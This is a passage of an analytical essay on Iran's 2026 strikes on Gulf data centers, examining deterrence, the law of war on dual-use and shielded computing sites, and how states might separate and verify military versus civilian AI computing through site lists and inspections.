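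If the report is right, the UAE responded to an actual attack with dispersal, air defense and hardening. Its officials apparently didn't look for more civilian neighbors or tenants. Moving military data into mountains would separate some military computing from civilian computing, though probably to protect the data rather than to reassure Iran. The separation would be consistent with MAIM, but the fortification would weaken it. Still, a country under drone attack has little reason to keep its data centers exposed for the sake of deterrence between the United States and China.

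Reuters' sources confirmed that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra, an air base with American troops, which Iran attacked during the war. The base may bring better air defenses to the area, but it also attracts missiles. An Emirati company, G42, is building the site, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to operate it. Larry Ellison of Oracle says the completed site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models, which would give it civilian users across the country. Iran threatened the site by name before it opened.

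### Did the United States treat the strikes as a tripwire?

A Gulf ruler might have hoped that an attack on an American company's data center would bring the United States into the conflict. The strikes are only a partial test of this, because the United States was already fighting Iran when Iran hit Amazon's data centers. Washington could still have announced a specific punishment for the attacks, as Harding of CSIS would want, but the publicly reported reasons for its later threats and strikes were different.

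In April President Trump threatened Iran's power plants and bridges over the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to eWeek. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* says a June ceasefire collapsed after Iran fired on tankers, and that Washington has called its strikes in recent months limited or defensive. American commanders may have chosen some targets partly in response to the damage to Amazon. If so, they did not say so publicly, and keeping that reason private does little to discourage the next attack.

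One possible reason is that the losses Amazon described were buildings, power and data, and not the soldiers' deaths that a tripwire relies on.

Iran has instead tried to use the data centers as hostages against Washington. In a November interview with CNN, summarized by IBTimes UK, Rezaei claimed that the center of the American economy was now within Iran's reach and predicted a crisis worse than 1929 if the United States resumed the war. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, interprets this as an attempt to make renewed American action more costly. About half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN expected sustained attacks to cause serious regional damage but thought the American economy would be safe.

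Such threats have a poor record so far. In April, Iran threatened to annihilate American and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iranian power infrastructure, and pointed to Stargate UAE as a target. On April 9, Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) was already describing a ceasefire, so it's hard to tell whether the threat had any effect that month. Iran says the United States bombed the Darkhovin plant in July despite the threat. Iran then claimed an attack on a Bahrain site that was already offline and, as far as is publicly known, left Stargate UAE alone.

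If the United States holds back, it will be hard to tell whether Rezaei's threat was the reason, because Trump had called a return to war "highly unlikely" earlier in November, before Rezaei made the threat.

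## Does the law of war allow such a shield, and does the law help it work?

Iran's claim that Amazon's data centers supported enemy forces was a legal argument as well as a political one, because the law of war lets each side attack objects that help the other side fight. It also requires attackers to limit harm to civilians, which might help a civilian shield work, but it restricts what a defender may do with its own civilians.

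Most of the relevant rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to it, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Those three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states have come to accept as binding through their practice, and Just Security treats the main targeting rules as custom. The rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. They would also bind a rival that bombed a data center in peacetime, because the strike would begin an armed conflict. The UN Charter separately governs whether the rival had any right to use force.

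### Is the data center a military objective?

A targeting lawyer first asks whether the building is a military objective. To qualify under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, its nature, location, purpose (intended future use) or current use must make "an effective contribution to military action," and destroying or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either requirement is a civilian object, and nobody may deliberately attack it.

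According to Just Security, the first test is fairly easy to pass. A data center passes if it stores military intelligence, helps plan operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel records for the Army's park rangers. The military work has to take place in that building, so a company's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make all its data centers lawful targets. Iran's March 31 list, which named whole companies, therefore had little legal value.

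The second test rules out attacks whose benefit is only speculative. A backup elsewhere doesn't change the result, according to both Just Security and *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. But Just Security adds that a backup reduces the advantage that lawyers weigh against civilian harm.

A rival planning a maiming attack would struggle to meet these tests. Suppose a company with no military customers is training a frontier model, and the rival fears that the finished model would let the company's state dominate it. Just Security's standard for future military use is near certainty, and a fear about what a model might make possible probably doesn't meet it. An attack on a purely civilian training site would then be unlawful, even if the rival sincerely believed that its survival was at stake. Past use isn't enough either, so a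 data center that trained a model for an army is no longer a lawful target after the army has moved the model elsewhere.

A military tenant largely removes this legal obstacle. If the building also hosts an air force's targeting software, the rival can lawfully attack the building for that reason, and the strike will also end the training run.

Being next door to military work is less risky. Lawyers generally assess plainly distinct buildings separately, even if a covered walkway joins them, according to legal scholar Michael Schmitt's essay *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021). A civilian data hall can therefore keep its protection when the hall beside it is a target. A building also becomes civilian again once its military use ends, unless there is evidence that the use will resume. But Moffet and Travers suggest in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) that a data center inside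 a secure military area may be a military objective because of its location. This could apply to the Army's planned sites at Fort Bliss and Dugway.

### What if the attacker isn't sure?

Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt about whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's forces must presume that it is not. The Pentagon used to deny in its law-of-war manual that customary law contained any such presumption. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), leading experts had called this position a "clear error," and the Pentagon revised it in July 2023.

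Attackers are rarely certain that a target is military, and the law doesn't require them to be. According to Just Security, how much doubt is acceptable depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm a mistake would do to civilians. But attackers must do everything feasible to check first. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, stresses that they can't attack a building and find out afterward whether it was a target. If Iran really struck Amazon's data centers to identify their military role, as its state television said, the strikes were unlawful.

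Cloud companies don't disclose where they run their work, so even an attacker acting in good faith may be unable to learn what a particular building is being used for on a particular day. This doubt gives some legal protection to a government that keeps its military tenants secret. For those tenants to act as a tripwire, however, the government has to tell its rival about them, which removes the doubt and the protection that comes with it.

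### How much civilian harm is too much?

Even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates.

Co-tenancy and co-location therefore have opposite legal effects. Military tenants can make the whole building a lawful target. The expected deaths of civilians who live nearby can make an attack on it unlawful, though their presence doesn't change the building's legal status.

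There is no formula for deciding when civilian harm is excessive, but the more important a military site is, the less legal protection it gets from having civilians nearby. Suppose a strike on a building would probably kill 40 residents. Most lawyers would call that excessive if the strike would only slow an army's spare-parts planning for a few days. They might accept it if the building was guiding missiles toward the attacker's cities.

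In the earlier model of the attacker's decision, V stood for everything the rival hoped to gain by stopping the project. The military advantage that counts in law is narrower. A rival may badly want to avoid being dominated ten years from now, but that is hard to describe as a concrete and direct advantage.

Harm to civilians who depend on a data center from a distance counts for less legally than harm to its neighbors. According to Just Security, lawyers agree that inconvenience doesn't count, so an attacker could ignore the Dubai residents who lost access to their bank accounts unless the outage led to something like severe hunger. The deaths of patients because a hospital lost its records would count, but only if the attacker could have foreseen the deaths. Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of a service counts when nobody suffers physical harm.

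Attackers usually don't know which services a building supports, so *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) suggests that technology companies tell potential attackers how a strike would harm civilians. The suggestion makes sense if the attacker's lawyers have some influence. But an attacker that wants to disrupt civilian life, as Iran may have wanted to, could use the same information to choose its targets.

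### What must the attacker do to reduce the harm?

Article 57 requires precautions even when the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Attackers must choose weapons and tactics that minimize that harm as far as feasible, and they must give an effective warning if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least.

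An attacker might be able to stop an army's computing by bombing either a data center in a city or a substation in a field outside it. Article 57 favors the substation if the resulting outage would harm no more people than bombing the data center would. Just Security suggests that a cyber operation could sometimes cut off the military's access without an explosion. The law thus favors methods that a civilian shield does little to discourage. It also calls for the attacker to warn residents, whose departure would weaken the shield.

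### Do the civilian parts of a shared building count?

The term "dual-use" has no legal meaning, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in the *Yale Law Journal*. An object is either a military objective or a civilian object. Lawyers mostly agree that one military use can make a whole building a military objective, but they disagree about whether damage to its civilian parts still counts as civilian harm when judging whether an attack is proportionate.

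According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that if an attacker can't hit one part of a building without damaging the rest, the entire building is the target, and damage to its civilian parts doesn't enter the proportionality calculation. Denmark's 2020 military manual takes a similar position. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, holds that attackers must count the damage to the civilian parts. It worries that otherwise a minor military use of a building would exclude the rest from the calculation, however important the rest was.

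To compare the two views, imagine a data center where 10 percent of the servers select targets for an army. The rest hold a hospital's records and process card payments. A missile would destroy the building, kill some people inside and nearby, and leave the hospital without its records for several days.

| Expected result of the strike | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 technicians and 10 neighbors die | Counts | Counts |
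| 2 hospital patients die because of the outage | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Nearby apartments suffer damage | Counts | Counts |
| The civilian 90 percent of the servers burn | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Shops can't take cards for a week | Doesn't count | Uncertain |

The last result is uncertain under the Red Cross view because the Red Cross wants attackers to consider the loss of a building's civilian use, but lawyers generally disregard inconvenience to civilians.

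Both views count all 17 deaths, so in this example they would probably lead to the same decision. They are more likely to differ over a shared data center in the desert, where a strike at night would kill nobody. A planner who followed the American view would have almost no civilian harm to weigh, while one who followed the Red Cross view would still have to ask whether stopping the army's work justified destroying the other 90 percent of the servers.

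The 10 percent figure matters less than it seems to, because neither view sets a minimum share of military work and the military advantage of an attack depends on what the servers doing that work are used for. Destroying a data center that uses a tenth of its servers to select targets may give an attacker a greater advantage than destroying one that uses all of its servers to schedule truck repairs.

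The technicians count only as long as they are civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. UNIDIR asks whether running a shared data center could ever amount to direct participation. Adjusting the targeting model during a battle might, though replacing a failed disk almost certainly wouldn't.

Israel's position is also less sweeping than the table suggests. According to Articles of War, its forces count damage to civilian property inside a building, such as furniture. Just Security treats servers as part of the building because they are probably fixed in place. But many companies keep their own equipment in rented cages, and a bank could argue that its servers are more like furniture than part of the building.

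Schmitt, who also co-wrote the Just Security analysis, thinks both views are flawed. The American view can permit strikes that hurt civilians far more than they help the attacker. The Red Cross view could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, since more civilian use would bring more legal protection. He also thinks the Red Cross view is hard to reconcile with the treaty, because the proportionality rule protects only civilians and civilian objects, and both sides agree that the building is a military objective.

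Schmitt proposes a third reading, which would treat a whole building as a target only if the attacker cannot find and strike the military part alone. Otherwise, the rest of the building would count as civilian. In May 2021 Israel destroyed a 12-story tower in Gaza that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors and that the Israeli military could not destroy only those. If so, the whole tower was a target under Schmitt's reading. In a data center, this reading would protect the civilian halls if the army kept its servers in a separate hall that an accurate weapon could hit, but not if the army's work was scattered across the building. Schmitt knew of no state that had adopted this reading.

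### Were the Gulf strikes lawful?

Moffet and Travers call Iran's strikes on the Amazon data centers likely war crimes. They argue that there is no public evidence of military use, and that even if there were, a missile can't hit a military server without also hitting the civilian one beside it, so the attack might still be indiscriminate. Their point about evidence is stronger, because the argument about servers goes beyond both main views of shared buildings, under which the building as a whole can be a lawful target.

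Just Security is more cautious, concluding that the strikes were unlawful if armed forces were neither using the data centers nor almost certain to use them. If armed forces were using them, too little information is public to say whether the civilian harm was excessive or whether Iran took enough care.

The same questions apply to attacks by Iran's enemies. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Hickey and colleagues. Moffet and Travers say there isn't enough information to judge those attacks.

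Iran's later threats had even less legal support. Damage to a power plant doesn't make a data center a military objective in retaliation, and Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, although it's disputed whether that ban binds states outside the treaty. Under the usual reading, harming the American economy isn't a military advantage. The United States reads the law more broadly, as allowing attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Iran could try to use that argument against American cloud companies.

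### May a state use civilians as a shield?

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make places immune from attack, especially to shield military objectives. The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of its study of customary law, finds that the ban binds every state and reports no official practice to the contrary. When Iraq held foreigners at strategic sites in 1990, many governments condemned it, and the United States called it a war crime.

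The ICRC concludes that a state commits the offense of using human shields only if it intentionally puts military objectives and civilians together with the specific aim of preventing an attack. A government that moved its army's targeting computers into a city data center so that nobody would bomb them would seem to fit this definition, even though the residents were there first. Most known cases, however, involve soldiers taking people to a target, so a prosecutor would be applying the rule to an unusual situation. A government that put the computers there to save money would not be guilty of the offense.

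Intent is hard to prove without internal documents, because a government can nearly always find some advantage in the site it chose.

The ban also fits some kinds of entanglement badly. The ICRC's definition covers the shielding of military objectives, so a government that builds apartments around an AI training site with no military use may not be breaking this rule. The question is still open, because the treaty's wording is a little broader and also mentions "certain points or areas." Civilian dependence is another gap. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share cloud services with hospitals risk using the population as a "digital shield," but the ban concerns where people are, and a hospital may be hundreds of miles from the data center it depends on.

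### Must a state keep military computing away from civilians?

Whatever its intent, a defender must take passive precautions, which are steps to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks. Under Article 58, each side must, "to the maximum extent feasible," try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

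Lawyers disagree about how much separation this requires for data centers. Moffet and Travers think states have a duty to keep military and civilian data centers physically apart, just as they must keep munitions factories out of residential areas. UNIDIR leaves the question open. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care against the computer*, call entirely separate networks the simplest way to comply but accept that separation will sometimes be impossible.

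The phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" doesn't support an absolute duty to separate. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that government data centers can't match. That is a plausible reason for renting the newest AI chips during a war, but a much weaker one for keeping an archive of phone calls in a commercial data center, because storage is easier to build. Where separation isn't feasible, Just Security suggests that armies could at least avoid the data centers that hospitals and banks rely on.

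Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping data centers away from cities, but Article 58's duty to avoid populated areas covers only military objectives. A company may build a purely civilian training site in a city, and the duty begins to matter when an army wants to use the site.

Once a war begins, it may be too late to move the building. Article 58 applies to "the Parties to the conflict," and in peacetime there are none. The ICRC says that the duty covers permanent as well as mobile military objectives and "should already be taken into consideration in peacetime." This makes sense because an army can drive a missile launcher out of town in an hour but needs years to replace a gigawatt campus. But "should" is weaker than "must," and a government could argue that its peacetime choice of site broke no rule. It would still have to do what was feasible once a war began, such as moving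 the army's work to another data center, which might take only days if the government had prepared for it.

Governments have little reason to fear punishment for neglecting this duty. The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2017) notes that an attacker can commit grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the most serious category of war crimes, while a defender who fails to take precautions faces no such liability. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes deliberate use of human shields a war crime, but the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the court.

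### Would a nuclear power plant make a better shield?

AI companies want nuclear power, and some data centers are close to reactors. In 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Article 56 gives such places unusual protection by prohibiting attacks on nuclear power plants, or on military objectives near them, that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

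A missile might hit a data hall half a mile from a reactor without releasing radiation, and then Article 56 wouldn't apply. Damage to power lines shared with the plant could be more dangerous, because the plant might lose its outside power, as Zaporizhzhia has. A nearby military objective also loses its protection if it gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A data center used to select targets every day could meet the first condition, but the attacker would also have to show that sabotage or a cyberattack wouldn't have worked.

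The plant itself is harder to attack lawfully. *Commingled Nuclear and Cyber Facilities* (Lasley 2025) argues that a state forfeits the protection of its nuclear facilities if it develops cyberweapons on the same computer systems. For a power plant, this claim goes further than the text of Article 56, under which the plant loses its special protection only if it supplies electricity that directly supports military operations and there is no other feasible way to end that support. Usually there would be another way, such as attacking the data center that uses the electricity.

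A state that deliberately put military computing beside a reactor would ignore another part of Article 56, which tells states at war to try to avoid placing military objectives near one. It also couldn't rely on an American attacker to follow the article, because the United States doesn't accept this special protection as customary law. American planners would still have to count deaths from radiation under the ordinary proportionality rule.

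### Which attackers does the law restrain?

If a defender unlawfully uses civilians as a shield, the attacker still has all its duties toward them under Article 51(8). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* reports that the Pentagon also requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to human shields, and that commanders must count them when deciding whether an attack would be excessive. A government can therefore break the law by surrounding its military computers with civilians and still benefit if its enemy obeys the law. Removing the attacker's duties would be worse for the civilians, who would lose their protection because of something their government did.

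The earlier model includes the rival's concern about breaking the law in H, the weight it puts on civilian harm. When H was zero, the rival was 30 better off striking the remote site. If the site were purely civilian and the rival valued avoiding a clearly unlawful attack at more than 30, it would hold back even without neighbors to shield the site. A military tenant could remove that protection, and would then have to add enough fear of retaliation to make up for it.

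If a rival ignores the law, the law has no weight in H and offers no protection. A Gulf state that fears Iran therefore has less reason to rely on the law than China would if it feared an American strike, because American commanders at least have to consult lawyers. But American restraint may be weakening. On March 2, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement," which Moffet and Travers interpret as a sign that the United States will not let legal distinctions restrain it. The remark doesn't prove that, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, so a government can relax them and still obey the law.

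## How could a state make separation visible and believable?

American rules should have kept Pentagon data out of the Gulf data centers that Iran attacked in March 2026. Iran had no way to check whether they did, so the rules gave it no reason to hold back. For separation to influence a rival, a government has to move its military computing and then show the rival that it has done so. The cheapest ways to separate military from civilian computing are the hardest for a rival to see.

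### What separation costs

The strongest form of separation is for the armed forces to run their own data centers, as South Korea's do. According to the defense website War on the Rocks, the country's Defense Integrated Data Center runs more than a thousand systems for the army, navy, air force and defense ministry. It replaced smaller military computer centers in many places. A rival can easily recognize it as military, and no civilian relies on it for banking or medical records.

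This seems affordable for ordinary military systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Cowiver Wins Contract for Next-Generation Intelligent SDDC-Based Defense Integrated Data Center* reports that Cowiver, a South Korean company, won a contract worth 16.41 billion won (about $12 million) for the center's next generation. The full cost is probably higher, because the telecom company KT heads a consortium working on the same project. The work also takes time. The same newspaper's *Replacement of Aging Equipment and Intelligent SW-Centered Operation* reports that the consortium signed its contract one September and held a design review the following year. It says a main aim was to replace equipment built before 2015.

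AI computing costs far more. The campus planned at Paducah, Kentucky, has a budget of $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, or about $56 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt military AI data center would cost $5.6 billion, well above the roughly $3.9 billion that the Pentagon has ordered under its joint cloud contract. Renting is cheaper mainly because armies need much more computing in wartime. An army that needs 100 megawatts in wartime and 20 in peacetime would have to buy 80 that mostly sit idle, while a cloud company can rent those 80 to other customers.

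Money may not be enough, either. UNIDIR says that only commercial cloud companies can currently manage computing on the scale modern military operations need. Even in South Korea, The Korea Times (2026) reports, the internet company Naver is offering the military its HyperCLOVA X models together with its cloud and data centers. If the military accepted the whole package, some of its work could end up in commercial buildings again.

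A cheaper option is a separate module for military users. The cloud company CloudFerro sells one called Bastion, a private cloud in a containerized data center. CloudFerro's *Sovereign Digital Infrastructure for Defence* says Bastion can operate inside a larger data center or cut off from outside networks. The company also advertises quick deployment, a sales claim that is plausible for factory-built equipment.

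A module's main limitation is capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that one megawatt corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A one-megawatt module could therefore run many useful military models but couldn't train a frontier one. It would cost about $56 million at the Kentucky rate. A module in its own fenced yard is visibly distinct from the civilian halls, and lawyers would probably assess it separately. If it were inside one of those halls, it couldn't be seen from outside, and a missile aimed at it would destroy the civilian servers too.

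The weakest form of separation is to keep military work out of data centers that support hospitals or banks, as Just Security has suggested. The army can still rent the newest chips, and the cloud company mostly has to change its rules about where each customer's software may run. That could take days and cost little if the company has spare room elsewhere. But the company needs to know which customers are essential, which can be difficult when a hospital's software supplier rents the servers. The buildings would also look the same to a rival after the change.

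A government would do better to start separating early, whichever form it chooses. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, cites a Lowy Institute analysis for the claim that military systems are now so deep inside commercial infrastructure that separating them under fire is impossible. "Impossible" is probably too strong for ordinary cloud work, because most of Amazon's customers left Bahrain during the war. Classified systems are harder to move because they need a suitably secure site.

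### Keeping AI away from other computing and from bases

Scher and Thiergart list ways for countries such as the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, including two rules about where AI data centers can be.

A rule could keep AI chips out of data centers that do other kinds of computing. Inspectors could then use methods that affect a whole building without disrupting anyone else, such as measuring its electricity use to look for undeclared AI work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If other servers shared the building and their power use varied between 30 and 50 megawatts from day to day, the 20-megawatt difference could hide roughly 15,000 chips. The rule would also make it easier to shut down the AI in an emergency, because unplugging the building wouldn't cut off a hospital, and a rival that could demand a shutdown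 would have an alternative to bombing.

The other rule would keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections on a base because inspectors might learn military secrets. The Army's planned campuses at Fort Bliss and Dugway could run into this problem.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both rules as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle, and estimate that each would take one to two years to design and implement. For these ratings, they assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, which they call very optimistic. They also have low confidence in most of their estimates. One to two years seems reasonable for choosing new sites but short for replacing a gigawatt campus already on a base.

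These rules are meant to help inspectors, and they wouldn't fully separate military from civilian work. An army's targeting model and a company's chatbot could still run in the same building if that building held only AI chips and wasn't on a base.

### The agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they tell each other where those sites are. The idea grew out of Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, which made Pakistan fear a similar attack by India. Mehmood (2024) recounts in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer an attack on its installations in Islamabad by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders made the promise publicly in December 1985, and their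 governments signed an agreement three years later.

The one-page *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every January 1, each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. There are no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India worried that it would lead to inspections, and the final text doesn't include the clause.

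India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations through the Kargil conflict and the crises of 2001–2002, 2016 and 2019, according to India TV's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations amid strained ties*. Telegraph India's *India and Pakistan continue over 30-year practice of nuclear facility list exchange* reports that they did so for the 35th year in a row on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting in May 2025. Mehmood concludes that both countries had complied through 2024, in peace and in conflict, although each had sometimes doubted the other.

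The 2025 fighting may have tested the agreement. Some people speculated that India had struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site linked to the country's nuclear weapons program. General Anil Chauhan, formerly India's top military officer, denied that India had targeted it. But he said a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches for a target, may have hit the site after failing to find a radar near Sargodha, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Chauhan has an obvious interest in calling it an accident. If he is right, India didn't violate the agreement, which covers only actions aimed at causing damage. Outsiders can't tell whether Kirana Hills is listed under the agreement, because the lists are secret.

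It's hard to know how much of the restraint is due to the agreement, because both countries have nuclear weapons and would have feared retaliation and fallout anyway. The lists do make it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance, and Mehmood argues that they have let both armies protect their nuclear sites with minimal defenses. A similar agreement about data centers might save money on interceptors.

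### What would a list of AI sites contain?

India and Pakistan don't have to prove what happens inside their nuclear sites, because their agreement protects both civilian and military ones. An AI version would protect every listed data center, including those that serve an army. Mazarr has proposed a similar promise between the United States and China. It would remove much of the need for separation, but it would also protect a state racing to build superintelligence, and MAIM is supposed to prevent that race.

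An agreement could instead protect only civilian data centers. By listing a building, a state would then be claiming that it is used for civilian purposes, and the other side would want to check. Such a list would fit MAIM's call for a visible distinction between dangerous projects and ordinary AI services, but it would need to include much more than coordinates.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible declaration of the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of a country's advanced AI chips. For an agreement about attacks, governments would probably also need to declare users and power supplies. Each entry would give a rival useful information, but would also reveal something the declaring country might prefer to keep secret.

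| Entry | Why a rival would need it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and boundaries | To know which buildings to spare | Little, if the site is already visible from space |
| Substations and cooling plants | To avoid shutting down the site by hitting something nearby | An easy way to disable it |
| Number and type of chips | To judge whether the site could train a frontier model | The size of the country's AI effort |
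| Hospitals, banks and other essential users | To estimate the harm from an outage | Where an outage would hurt most |
| Military users, or a statement that there are none | To know whether the site is protected | Where the armed forces do their computing |

The countries would also have to decide how large a data center must be to go on the list. Scher and Thiergart mention one megawatt as a possible threshold, which would cover thousands of data centers or more. They cite an estimate that only about 500 worldwide are above ten megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets, and AI companies might do the same.

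A short list is easier to check, but it would leave out many of the ordinary data centers that hospitals use. Those could still go on a separate list of sites that should not be attacked, which would not require chip counts or inspections.

### Could data centers have a protective emblem?

A red cross on a hospital roof marks the building as protected from attack. McKenzie and Massingham propose an equivalent for computers, "digital markings" that malicious code could recognize when it reached a protected system. The ICRC has also been working on a digital emblem, but for medical and humanitarian services, not data centers in general.

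A digital mark could protect part of a shared building from cyberattack if the attacker is willing to respect it. A hospital's records could carry the mark while the army's software on the next server did not, and a carefully written cyberattack could then spare the hospital. The mark would not help against a missile, which can't destroy one server and spare the one beside it.

SMEX, a digital rights organization in Beirut, argues that data centers should never be lawful targets. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them to the electric grid and sewage systems. Current law doesn't protect data centers that support military operations. SMEX partly accepts this, since it also asks governments and companies to build a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses. Without that firewall, full protection would give armies a good reason to move their computing into protected buildings.

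Inspections could make an emblem more believable. An international body could issue each emblem with a cryptographic signature that nobody else could forge, and withdraw the emblem if inspectors found military work in the building.

### Would a list help an attacker?

One objection is that a list of sites to spare is also a list of targets. According to Mehmood, Julian Spencer-Churchill of Concordia University thinks the India-Pakistan lists could help an aggressor carry out a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that the lists don't leave either country dangerously vulnerable. India TV notes that the agreement doesn't cover missile bases or command sites. This makes Mehmood's reply easier to believe, because an attacker that destroyed every listed site would still face retaliation.

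A list of AI data centers would probably reveal more about their uses than about their locations. The biggest campuses are hard to hide, and Iran's news agency Tasnim named its targets in the Gulf without a government declaration. Another War on the Rocks article argues that no data center can now rely on distance alone for safety, so keeping its location secret may not protect it for long. But Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. A list would therefore help a rival that wanted to destroy AI chips at least as much as one that wanted to spare hospitals.

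Inspection can't answer this objection and may make the problem worse, because an inspector who visits to count chips can also see the transformers. The two governments could reduce the risk by exchanging only coordinates and declared uses, and leaving the details of chips, power and cooling with a neutral inspectorate.

### Who would separate first?

A government that moves its army's software out of commercial data centers takes a risk if its rival doesn't do the same. Its civilian sites lose whatever protection the military tenants provided, and an enemy can bomb its military computing without disrupting civilian services such as banking. In South Korea's case, separation would put more than a thousand systems at risk in this way.

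India and Pakistan avoid this problem by exchanging their lists at the same time. According to the Pakistani Foreign Ministry's *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, officials in Islamabad give Pakistan's list to an Indian diplomat while India hands over its own in New Delhi. Two governments can't move entire computing systems at once, but they could proceed in stages. Each might clear military work from five data centers, then wait for inspectors to confirm that the other had done the same before starting on the next five. A government that found its rival cheating would then have exposed only five sites.

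Inspection is therefore a fairly good answer to this objection, if both governments allow it. The Soviet Union's resistance to inspections obstructed arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A satellite could spot a new military data center, but it couldn't show that the army had left the old one. Inspectors could check that, though they couldn't guarantee that the army wouldn't come back.

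### What if the work moves in minutes?

Unlike a missile silo, software may be moved between inspections. Suppose an army secretly uses a civilian data center 10 percent of the time. Inspectors who arrive at 12 random moments in a year have about a 72 percent chance of catching the army at least once. If the operator can move the work elsewhere while the inspectors are signing in at the gate, the chance falls to almost zero.

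Inspectors would need records of what happened while they were away. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests chips that log their own activity, and even inspectors who stay at the site permanently. Scher and Thiergart describe another method, in which the operator records its work and a verifier repeats a small part of it in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. They rate the method's feasibility "Medium" and estimate it would take one to five years. It would require access to code that a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

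These methods are mostly designed to detect large training runs and would be less useful for identifying military customers. An army summarizing drone video may run the same program as an insurance company summarizing accident video, so the logs could show which program ran without identifying the customer.

Military security rules make inspection somewhat easier. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reports that defense customers need closed networks, dedicated lines and private clouds. Pentagon rules also require separate hardware for more sensitive work. An inspector can look for locked cages and unexplained cables, which take much longer to install than software takes to move. Inspection could therefore answer the objection reasonably well for the most sensitive work. But less sensitive work can run on ordinary shared servers, and a government at war might suspend its own rules.

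Inspectors could also check whether a site is physically able to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of about 128, with very slow connections between the groups. Each group could still answer users' requests, but the groups would exchange data too slowly to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could verify the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart rate this "High" and say it would need one to two years, but they warn that better methods for training across distant chips could make it ineffective.

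### What if the army uses the model later?

A company can train a general-purpose model in a purely civilian data center and then sell it to an army. Naver, for example, has offered the South Korean military its commercial model HyperCLOVA X to support commanders' decisions. Anthropic's Claude is another example, and Just Security cites reports that American forces continued to use it during the 2026 war with Iran.

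Such later use doesn't make the training site a lawful target, but a rival that fears the model has a reason to attack before training ends, when the site may have no military users. The government could truthfully declare the site civilian, and inspectors could confirm it, but the rival could still fear the model just as much.

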